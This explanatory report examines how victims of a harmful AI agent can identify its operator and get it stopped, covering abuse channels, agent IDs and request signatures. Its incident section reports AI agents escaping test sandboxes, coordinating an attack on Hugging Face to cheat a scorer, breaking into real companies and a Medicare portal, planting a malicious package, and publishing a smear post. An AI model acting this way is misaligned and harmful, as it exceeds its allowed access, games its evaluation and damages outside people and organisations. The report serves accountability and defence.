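# Reporting a harmful AI agent and getting it stopped

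## Who can stop an AI agent, and what a stop request is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as browsing websites, sending messages or running code, with limited human direction. An agent can harm people who never chose to use it, either by accident or because someone set it to do so. Those people can't turn it off themselves, so they have to find someone who can and persuade them to do it. A *stop request* is a message that tells a responsible party that a particular agent is causing harm and asks them to pause it or shut it down.

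An invented example shows the parties involved. A small physiotherapy clinic takes appointments through a form on its website. A man who wants the earliest slot anywhere in the region has set an agent to find one, but has not told it when to stop looking. By Monday morning the agent is loading the form many times a second and repeatedly holding and releasing slots, so patients cannot open the page. The man is at work and does not know this is happening.

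The clinic is dealing with one *agent instance*, a single running copy of an agent with its own user, memory, tools and history. Thousands of other people may be running the same software without trouble. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an instance to a running program on a computer, which the operating system can monitor or restrict by its process number while the other programs keep running.

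The man is the *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the instance and can switch it off. His agent program runs on a server he rents from a company called the *host*. For each decision, the program sends text over the internet to a large language model and gets text back. The company that serves the model, the *model provider*, bills his account. The agent confirms bookings from an email address on a domain name that he bought from a registrar. All these companies, and the network and payment firms behind them, are *upstream parties*. The agent depends on their services, and each company can withdraw its own.

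| Party | What it sees | What it can switch off | What else that affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | His instructions, the agent's history and tools | The one instance | Nothing |
| Model provider | Text into and out of the model, with time, session and account | A session, the account, or the whole model | His other agents; with the whole model, every agent that uses it |
| Host | The customer's details, the server's load and traffic | The server or the customer's account | Anything else he runs there |
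| Registrar | The domain holder's contact and billing details | The domain | His website and email |
| Network company | Addresses and volume of traffic | A connection | Everyone behind that connection |
| Payment company | Charges and the account holder | A card or payment account | His other purchases |
| Clinic | An address and some behaviour | Access to its own site | Patients who share the address |

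Providers further upstream have less precise controls, and some of these don't stop the agent's activity. If the registrar suspends the man's domain, his email stops working but the flood continues. Cutting off access to the model won't stop the flood either if the agent has written a short script that reloads the form and left it running. The script doesn't need the model, so only the operator or the host can stop the script. The clinic's own block works immediately, but the agent can move to the next clinic on its list or come back from another address.

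### What the clinic can see

The clinic's web server logs a line for every request: the time, the page, an IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet) and a short description of the visiting software, which the software supplies and can make up. The clinic also has whatever name and email address the agent typed into the form. It can infer from the speed that no human is doing this, but it cannot tell an AI agent from an ordinary script, and nothing in the log reliably identifies the man or his model provider. The IP address is the best lead because it belongs to a host or network company. But Chan and colleagues warn that an address may not identify an instance, since addresses change and several users can share one.

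The model provider has the other half of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much like the clinic's, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's service. The service's owner can see the traffic but can't link it to an account. The provider has a record of every model call and the account it came from, but can't see what the agent then did. In the clinic's case, those calls might look like harmless, repeated requests for an early appointment. If the provider also records the address each call comes from, and the agent visits the clinic from the same server, that address might match the one the clinic sees. The addresses won't match if the agent browses through a proxy, and in either case the clinic would first have to guess which provider to ask.

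Human attackers are just as hard to trace, as Chocron and colleagues concede, but investigators do trace them by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and legal process. Chocron and colleagues argue that agents will produce incidents faster than people can work through them one at a time. That is plausible, though the evidence is indirect. They cite a 263% rise in reported software flaws between 2020 and 2025 and a forecast of how many business applications will include agents, but neither measures how many victims tried to find an operator.

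Specialists, like the clinic, can have trouble identifying who runs an agent. In September 2026 Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, told the Canadian government that agents had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June. The tactics matched earlier activity that Transluce had traced to OpenAI, but it would not confidently attribute these attempts to the company, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. An operator can also have trouble finding out what its own agents did. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) describes OpenAI searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to learn the full extent of its agents' actions.

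### Incident reports, stop requests and stop orders

A stop request is one kind of *abuse report*, a message in which an outsider tells a responsible party that something it runs is causing harm. It is easy to confuse with an incident report, which people write so that others can learn from what went wrong. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what an incident report should contain when an attacker compromises an agent. The aims they discuss include documenting the event, reproducing it and preserving evidence for a court, and they count near misses as a useful source of lessons. The operator holds much of what they want recorded, such as the agent's memory and its use of tools, so the clinic could not supply it.

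Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to authorities, but it does not give the people harmed a way to get a system switched off. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, although Pustozerova and colleagues note that later amendments postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

A *stop order* is a binding instruction from a court or public authority to pause, restrict or withdraw an AI system. Authorities also issue milder instructions. In October 2026, the Trump administration required AI companies to notify people affected by incidents involving their models and to fix the problems, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language news report. That instruction applied to AI companies as a group and did not depend on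 any one victim's complaint. A stop request, by contrast, comes from the person harmed, concerns one instance, and does not by itself bind anyone. The people who run incident databases cannot switch an agent off, so filing a report with them is not enough to stop it.

### Proposals for stopping an agent from outside

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, discusses the switch itself. It distinguishes the model developer from the *system deployer*, who builds and runs a system on top of the model, and from the *user*, who starts an instance and gives it its goals. The man in the clinic's case is both user and deployer. If he had used a company's appointment-finding app, the company would have been the deployer and would have run the instance for him.

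The paper calls the ability to turn an agent off *interruptibility*. A user should be able, at any time, to halt one category of actions (by revoking the agent's access to financial credentials, for example) or end the whole run. The agent should not be able to block the attempt, and the shutdown should also stop any sub-agents it has started. The shutdown should be graceful as well. For example, an agent that stops after sending two of five meeting invitations could leave behind a script that warns the two recipients. The clinic's agent could leave one that releases the slots it was holding.

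None of that helps while the man is at work with his phone off. Shavit and colleagues want two backups for when a user is unable or unwilling to act: the system deployer, and the data-centre operator or chip owner whose hardware the system runs on. If these parties could have halted significant ongoing harm and did not, they might bear some of the responsibility. To act, they may need to know roughly what agents they are running, which reduces privacy. The paper leaves open how an outsider can tell a user that his agent is causing harm, and when an outsider has a right or a duty to stop it.

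To address anonymity, Shavit and colleagues propose *attributability*. Each agent instance could carry a unique identifier linked to its user and to other accountability information, so that anyone who misuses an agent can expect it to be traced back to them. Identification could stay optional in many settings to limit surveillance, while services could require it for high-stakes actions such as financial transactions. A small clinic's booking form might well not require it. Shavit and colleagues also accept that identifiers do little for people whom an agent harms without interacting with them directly.

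In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed the identifier into a fuller scheme. Their *agent ID* combines a unique string for one instance of an agent with information about that instance, such as past incidents or the name of its deployer. One of their scenarios is close to the clinic's. A user's agent gathers recommendations from many websites and presents its ID to each. By chance, or because of a malicious instruction hidden in something it reads, the agent begins to spam forums and overload services. Each service notices, blocks the agent and uses the ID to notify the deployer. The deployer receives several reports about the same ID, investigates, and may then shut the agent down and tell the user.

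The scheme's advantage over ordinary blocking is that it can combine complaints about the same agent. A service that revokes an agent's access key or blocks its address protects only itself, and other services can't use that key to identify the agent. If the man's agent had troubled forty clinics, a shared identifier would show that their forty reports concerned a single instance, giving whoever received them a good reason to investigate and showing which instance to look at. Warning the user directly could also work, but Chan and colleagues think a careless user with many agents in the background may not notice, and they see the ID as a backup.

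The paper acknowledges that a deployer may not respond, and that if IDs are easy to forge, an attacker's agent can pose as someone else's and get an innocent user blamed. The scheme it works out also assumes that a deployer runs the agent for the user, so it doesn't cover people who run agents for themselves, on their own or rented machines. The man with the rented server is one of those people, so the clinic would have had no ID to quote even if every deployer had adopted the scheme. The paper leaves the practical details for future work.

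The 2025 paper turns to the receiving end. Companies that deploy agents already monitor them, Chan and colleagues observe, but much of the harm happens out of their sight: whoever runs agent A does not see what A's messages did to agent B. Reports from outside could fill the gap, and the paper divides a system for handling them into three parts. People and agents need tools to collect information about an incident and file a report. The receiver needs a way to pick out the informative reports and keep spurious ones from burying it. It also needs methods of analysing and responding that still work when the number of reports grows. (The paper treats the undoing of an agent's actions separately.)

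They found that companies ran schemes for narrow purposes, such as rewards for finding bugs, and that civil society groups ran broader databases of incidents. They wrote that "no mechanisms yet commit government or industry to respond" to the incidents in those databases. For someone in the clinic's position, this is the most important sentence in the paper, because better forms and filters do not stop an agent if whoever receives the report is free to do nothing. The finding applies to schemes built for AI incidents, and the older channels for complaints about hosting and domain names have their own rules.

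That survey found that existing programmes collected reports only from humans in 2025, but this has since changed. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported in September 2026 on two new hotlines through which agents can report other agents. According to Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen*, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research built one for agents that can only fetch web pages, and the other, agenthotline.ai, takes reports from both agents and humans. It is doubtful that agents will use them. A researcher quoted by Cadena 3 said that of the thousands of agents involved in OpenAI's breach of the AI company Hugging Face, five or six considered raising the alarm and none did. A hotline also cannot switch off another company's agent, so a report still has to reach someone who can.

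Even if the clinic's message gets that far, it is unclear who must respond, how quickly, and after what verification. The proposals of 2023 and 2024 rely on the user and the deployer, who in this case are the same absent man. The suggestion that a data-centre operator might share responsibility does not oblige the operator to answer the clinic's email. The 2024 scenario has the deployer investigate but sets no deadline, and the clinic is losing bookings by the minute. The host has only the clinic's word that the traffic is unwanted, and a rival could send the same complaint about a harmless agent. Shavit and colleagues also point out that switching off even a malfunctioning agent can do more harm than good if it is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

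## How long it took to stop agents in the incidents of 2026

The clinic in the example needs to notice the harm, work out who operates the agent, contact them, get the agent stopped and learn what happened, ideally in one morning. Four real incidents from 2026 have enough public dates to show how long some of those steps took, though many of the dates come from the companies whose agents caused the harm. The steps often happened out of order. One attack ended a week before anyone knew whose agents were behind it. In two other incidents, victims learned of the break-in only when the operator told them.

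### MJ Rathbun and Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. An agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change, which he rejected. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his reputation, according to his account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

Shambaugh could see the agent's blog and its account on GitHub, the site where it had submitted its code, and he knew it ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. None of this identified the operator. The timing of the posts suggested that a person had not written them. The code submission, the attack and a later apology fell within one continuous stretch of 59 hours, and the long posts followed each other too quickly for a person to have researched and typed them. He also found a few clues to the operator's location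 and background, but kept them private because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

Shambaugh's search never publicly identified the operator. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared, then came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Even if Shambaugh had correctly guessed one of the providers, its records would have been incomplete.

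The operator was hard to find, and also did not act on the complaint when it reached them indirectly. The agent had already told its operator about the angry reaction, and the operator replied "you should act more professional" and left it running. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it.

Once they were in contact, Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. He also asked GitHub not to delete its account, so that a public record would remain. The account then became inactive. The operator probably complied, although inactivity doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. Nobody can check the operator's story. Shambaugh estimates a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. In either case, the person responsible would have known about the harm from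 the start.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many found each other through a server that supplied software packages. They used it as a message board and later as a route to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

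OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July agents overloaded the package server. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet.

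In the attack on Hugging Face, a dataset that an agent had uploaded caused one of the company's servers to reveal its internal settings at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By 16:07 agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of servers. They copied credentials and four private code repositories. The last action Hugging Face could recover for its technical timeline was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July.

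Accounts differ on when Hugging Face detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, states that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on Monday, Hugging Face would have detected it on Saturday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

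Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The attack was also slowing down by itself. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the agents had found little that would help them trick the scorer. No stop request ended the attack, and OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

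Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack, so it reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published what it knew. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet realised how the attack connected them. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's report mentions no complaint from Hugging Face or the police before OpenAI found the link itself.

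That discovery began with an alert about OpenAI's own systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left in an outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the attacker had stolen them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

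Hugging Face had found a server name that pointed to OpenAI, although the public accounts do not establish when it found the name or whether it recognised whose it was. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know that they matched the break-in at Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection only when they compared credentials. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, and US lawmakers soon introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*.

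OpenAI took longer to shut down all the related work than to stop the test. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another saved version of a model from that family still in use and shut that down too. It is now building tools to find and halt test runs across the company.

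OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but staff also received the alert of 27 June and let the run continue. Outsiders have not checked the response. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent six days at OpenAI, but the company limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own investigation process. The timings for stopping the agents therefore come mainly from OpenAI.

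Hugging Face has also corrected its account of the campaign's length, the datasets involved and the role of third parties, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents had used an outside server labelled CyberGym as a launching point. On 30 July Hugging Face clarified that an unknown third party had set up and labelled the server, and that ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved. Investigators had trouble working out who was responsible for which machine, even with thousands of recorded actions to work from.

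### The OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), it broke into a Medicare statistics portal. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the Medicare health programme, did not detect the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next.

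After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI started a review of billions of test and training runs, during which it found the break-in. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. It explained what the model had done, offered evidence and a briefing, and reported no sign that the model had reached patient records.

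The email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where a member of Services Australia's cybersecurity team found it in a daily sweep at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The team started checking the claim after the weekend, confirmed the weakness on 15 September with help from its penetration testers, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day. Australia's assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, later complained that OpenAI's notice had not been timely, complete or properly addressed, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. OpenAI lost far more time than Services Australia did. The portal stayed open for 88 days after the break-in, and Services Australia had the email for fewer than six of them.

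The news then moved slowly through the government. On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that morning. By then the public had waited 97 days, including the two weeks since OpenAI had told Services Australia.

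It is not publicly known when the agent stopped. Its run may have ended on its own soon after the break-in, and the agency found no evidence of continuing access. By September the useful response was to close the portal, and an outsider's request to stop the agent would not have done that. The incident was also fairly minor. The agent read aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to OpenAI's statement in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Ministers said that the agent's contacts with three other government sites appeared to be normal use of public information.

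### Anthropic's models in three organisations

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. It found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the tests back to April. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July.

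The models were doing exercises that required finding a piece of data hidden on a fictional network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, a company that ran the tests, had left the connection open. Neither company noticed until Anthropic's extra monitoring in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company, got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In two of those runs, it recognised that the target was probably real but reasoned that it must still be part of the exercise, according to Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests*.

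In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library of Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installed new packages. Claude took credentials from that company and used them to reach more of its systems. PyPI's removal of the package is the fastest intervention in these incidents whose timing is known. PyPI did not need to know who the operator was to act. The removal stopped further downloads, but it could not undo the theft of the credentials.

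According to a short Russian news item, TVC's *ИИ-модели Claude взломали системы трех организаций*, Anthropic reported that two of the three organisations had known nothing until it contacted them, and that it was still trying to reach the third. If so, even a large company that knows exactly what its agent did can have trouble reaching the victim.

Far fewer dates are available for a similar case at Google. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report mainly about the Medicare breach, says that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Google confirmed the incident in September. The report calls this the first known case of its kind, which does not fit with Anthropic's tests going back to April.

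### Where the time went

In the table, day 0 is the day the harm began. "Not public" marks a date missing from the public accounts.

| Incident | Harm begins | Victim notices | Operator becomes known | Victim and operator make contact | Agent stops | Victim learns the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MJ Rathbun | Day 0, when the post appeared | Exact day not stated | Never publicly by name | About day 6, when the operator came forward | After contact; exact day not public | About day 6 |
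| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 11 to 13 July; accounts differ | 20 July (day 9) | 16 or 17 July, with neither aware of the link; 20 July with the link found | Attack over by 13 July (day 2); OpenAI starts stopping runs 19 July (day 8); last model version off 29 July (day 18) | 20 July (day 9) |
| OpenAI and Medicare (Australian time) | 19 June | Did not notice | Known to OpenAI by 12 August (day 54) | OpenAI's email arrives 10 September (day 83) | Not public | Staff read the email 11 September (day 84) |
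| Anthropic and three organisations | From April; exact days not public | Two did not notice; third not public | Late July, by Anthropic | Two by the time of disclosure, exact days not public; third not yet reached | Not public; PyPI removed one package after about an hour | Two when Anthropic contacted them; third not public |
| Google and three companies | May; exact day not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

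Only the Rathbun and Hugging Face cases let us compare the time taken to find an operator with the time taken to stop an agent. In the Hugging Face case, nine days passed before anyone connected the attack to OpenAI, while OpenAI's responders stopped test runs five and a half hours after an alert. In the Rathbun case, Shambaugh waited about six days for contact, and the agent's account went quiet some time after that. Finding the operator therefore seems to have taken longer than stopping the agent, but the five and a half hours understate OpenAI's delay. Its staff took 22 days from an earlier alert, on 27 June, to decide that the tests had to stop.

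The evidence that companies were slow to notify victims is weaker. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, and Anthropic seems to have reached two of its three victims within about nine days of starting its review. The long delay was in the Medicare case, where notification took 29 days. OpenAI was working through an enormous number of runs and eventually alerted more than 100 organisations, which may explain part of the delay. In September it reportedly promised to disclose incidents publicly within six business days, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If a similar limit had applied to private notices in August, Services Australia would have been notified before the end of that month.

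A better way to send stop requests would have helped less than these delays suggest. Services Australia and at least two of Anthropic's victims could not have sent one, because they did not know anything was wrong. If Hugging Face had recognised OpenAI's server name as soon as it noticed the attack, and OpenAI had acted within hours, they might have cut the attack short by a day or two. They would also have caught the agents that were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Shambaugh could have made his request sooner, but the operator had already heard about the harm and chosen to carry on.

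Four of the five operators in the table are large AI companies that were running tests. They keep detailed records and have the resources to search them. Test runs also tend to end when their time or computing budget runs out. The clinic's booking agent has an absent operator and no such limit, so the closest match is Rathbun, but one case can't show how long absent operators usually take to respond.

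Because some cases are missing, the known ones could make stopping an agent look faster or slower than it usually is. Anthropic's incidents and the Medicare breach came to light because the Hugging Face attack prompted reviews, and operators who never search their records won't find incidents to disclose. If nobody can confidently attribute an incident, such as the attempts on Library and Archives Canada's website, there is no date on which the operator was identified, so no average can include it, however long the victim waits. On the other hand, a host that quietly shuts down a misbehaving agent within an hour is unlikely to make the news.

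METR has documented 44 incidents in which large AI companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. That would make the dates more trustworthy, but the 44 known incidents are not enough to work out how often agents harm outsiders or how long victims usually wait. The five cases here also can't be used to estimate how long an abuse desk would take, because none has a public record of an outsider's request leading a model provider or host to switch off an agent.

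## Finding the operator and a working contact

The clinic first has to use a line in its web log to find the address of someone who will read a complaint. It may have up to five clues: an IP address, a domain name from the agent's email, the visiting software's description of itself, an account name and, if the agent attached one, a cryptographic signature. Each clue leads to a different party. Most of the directories that help with the search are older than AI agents and usually give a company's mailbox, so the clinic should not expect to learn the man's name.

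### Looking up the IP address

The IP address is the hardest clue to fake. A web server and its visitor exchange several messages before a page loads, and a visitor using a false address would never receive the server's replies. The clinic can still write down the wrong address if its website sits behind a service that filters traffic, because the log may show that service's address for every visitor and keep the real one in a separate field. The clinic also needs the exact time and time zone of the visit, because a host may give the same address to another customer an hour later.

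Five regional internet registries hand out blocks of addresses to hosts and network companies and keep public records of who holds each block. For decades people searched these records with the WHOIS protocol, which returns plain text in whatever layout the registry chose. Its successor, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), returns the record in a standard format and labels each contact with a role, such as "abuse". The clinic can do the search on a free website in about a minute and usually gets an email address at the company that holds the block.

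That company may not be the man's host. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard for identifying bots, point out that addresses on cloud platforms have layers of ownership. The platform registers an address as its own, and a business that rents machines there may publish the same address as its agent's. If the man rents from a reseller, the platform has to pass the complaint to the reseller before it can reach him. If his agent runs in a browser on his laptop, the address leads to his home broadband company. If he uses a proxy, the address may lead to a household that has nothing to do with him.

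The registries try to keep abuse contacts working. RIPE NCC, which covers Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, requires address holders to publish an abuse mailbox and tests it at least once a year, mostly with software that checks whether it can receive messages. APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, emails its contacts every six months and expects someone to respond within 15 days. ARIN, which covers the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, asks contacts once a year to confirm their details and marks those who don't answer within 60 days as invalid. These tests catch dead mailboxes, but they don't show whether anyone reads the complaints, or how soon. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia sat unread for more than a day in a working mailbox.

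### Looking up the domain name

The man's agent confirms its bookings from an email address on his domain. Those emails are better evidence than an address typed into a booking form, which proves little because anyone can type anyone's address. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages, and the domain's owner publishes the key for checking the signatures, so the clinic's mail provider can often confirm that a message came from that domain.

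The simplest next step is to email abuse@ followed by the domain. RFC 2142, an internet standard from 1997, reserves abuse@ for complaints about behaviour and security@ for security problems. Nobody enforces the convention, and a man who bought a domain for his own email has probably never set up an abuse mailbox. If he has, the message will reach the right person, but he may not see it until he finishes work.

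RDAP also covers domain names. For common endings such as .com, the record gives the registrar's abuse email address and telephone number, but seldom the holder's name. Interisle Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that public records did not identify the holders of 86.5% of domains under such endings. The figure was 24% before ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, changed its rules in 2018 in response to European privacy law.

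The details that remain visible can be false. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 8.65% of .com, .net and .org domains had obviously false or incomplete contact data in at least one required field. It reported 45 of these records to ICANN, and 33 were still uncorrected a month later. Both figures are two decades old and concern domain holders, so the clinic can't use them to estimate how likely its complaint to a host or registrar is to bounce.

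A newer convention, security.txt, puts the contact on the website. Under RFC 9116, published in 2022, an organisation places a small text file at a fixed location on its site, with contact details and an expiry date. The file is meant for people who have found a security flaw, but a company's security team may well know who handles a runaway agent. An attacker who has broken into the site can change the file to redirect reports to themselves. The man's domain may also have no website.

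### What the software and the account reveal

Visiting software sends a description of itself, called a *user-agent string*, but the clinic can't rely on it alone because it may be false. Some companies publish the strings and IP ranges their agents use, and a visitor that matches both is very probably theirs.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information as of the end of 2025. Only seven published stable user-agent strings and IP ranges. Six used strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Anthropic's documentation gave the names its bots use, such as Claude-User, but no fixed IP ranges, because the bots used service providers' addresses. A site could read the name but could not check it against a published list of addresses.

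The check matters because anyone can copy a string. Meunier and Major also note that an agent may identify itself as a browser because it is running one, and because some pages won't display properly otherwise. A Chrome string therefore doesn't prove bad intent. But some companies seem to want their agents to blend in. Staufer and colleagues note that Browser Use markets its agent as browsing "like a human", and that Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

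An account name helps if the agent acted through the platform that issued it. The platform can pass on a message or suspend the account even if it doesn't know the operator's real name. It doesn't have to publish what it knows, as Scott Shambaugh found when he tried to trace MJ Rathbun from a GitHub account. The clinic has less information than he did, because its form accepts any name and isn't connected to a platform.

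### Signed requests

A signature would solve the copying problem. Meunier and Major are drafting a signature scheme for the Web Bot Auth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. An agent's provider holds a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address, and the site fetches the public key to check the signature. Whoever made a valid signature holds the matching private key, so someone who merely copied the agent's name could not have made it.

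Only one of the 30 agents in the Index signed its requests in this way. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, each of the agent's requests gives its source as https://chatgpt.com, while its user-agent string can look like ordinary Chrome. A clinic that kept only the usual log line would see what looked like a person using a browser. If it also recorded the signature, it would have OpenAI's name and evidence that OpenAI could not easily dismiss as a forgery.

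The clinic still wouldn't have the man's name, because every user's agent signs as chatgpt.com. Meunier and Major advise a developer with two different agents to give each its own keys, but the scheme does not give each user's running copy a separate identity. OpenAI would have to use its own records to work out which copy made the request, based on the time and the page requested. It probably could if it keeps such records, which is a good reason for the clinic to include exact times in its report.

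Even a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", according to the draft, and it doesn't show that the agent is harmless. An operator can abandon one web address and set up another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. Their scheme is for honest agents whose operators want sites to recognise them. The clinic can't conclude anything from a missing signature either, since most web requests carry none.

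A thief who steals a provider's key can pass off an agent as the provider's. The only remedy is for the provider to take the key down, and each site goes on accepting the key until it next refreshes its copy. Honest providers also replace their keys from time to time, so a clinic that waits a month to check a signature may find that the public key is gone. The clinic should check at once and keep a copy of the key with the log.

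Even if all of this works and the clinic has a verified web address, the file of keys there lists no contact. Meunier and Major recommend including only the active keys, to avoid exposing more about the provider than a site needs for its check. The clinic still has to try abuse@ or look up the domain, though it now knows which domain to look up.

### Agent cards and registries

A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), describes a small public file in which a bot's provider states its name, its purpose, how much traffic to expect from it and how to get in touch. The "contacts" field holds one or more addresses, and the proposal's example is a bot-support mailbox. A site owner whose booking page is flooded could use these addresses to reach the provider.

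The contact field is optional, however, like nearly everything else on the card. It gives a general contact, and the card has no separate entry for abuse. The provider fills in the card. A valid card shows that whoever controls the web address published it, but Guerreiro and colleagues warn sites not to treat its claims about behaviour as verified. They also describe registries that list many cards, but a registry can require a login, and someone could list a card with another company's details.

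The link between a signed request and a card isn't settled. Guerreiro and colleagues want the request to point to the card with an extra label, but sites following the main draft would currently ignore any entry with such a label. The 27 October 2026 version of their proposal lists this conflict as a problem still to fix. The working group has not adopted the proposal, which is an individual one.

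Another kind of card comes from Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents use each other's services. An A2A agent publishes its card at a fixed location on its domain, so that other agents can find out what it does and how to reach it. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the card's "provider" field contains an organisation's name and a reference web address, both as plain text. In the Agentic AI Foundation's sample card, these are "A2A Samples" and example.com. Such placeholders are fine in a sample, but a careless operator could publish equally useless details.

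The card can also leave the provider out. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which covers version 1 of the protocol, requires the agent's name, description and version but not its provider. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the provider and a signature on the card as optional. The protocol reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and specification.website describes its adoption as early. Staufer and colleagues found the protocol in six of the 30 agents they studied, and all six were business platforms.

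I doubt that better provider fields would help the clinic much. An A2A card advertises an agent that others can call, but the man's agent does the calling and can flood a booking form without ever publishing a card.

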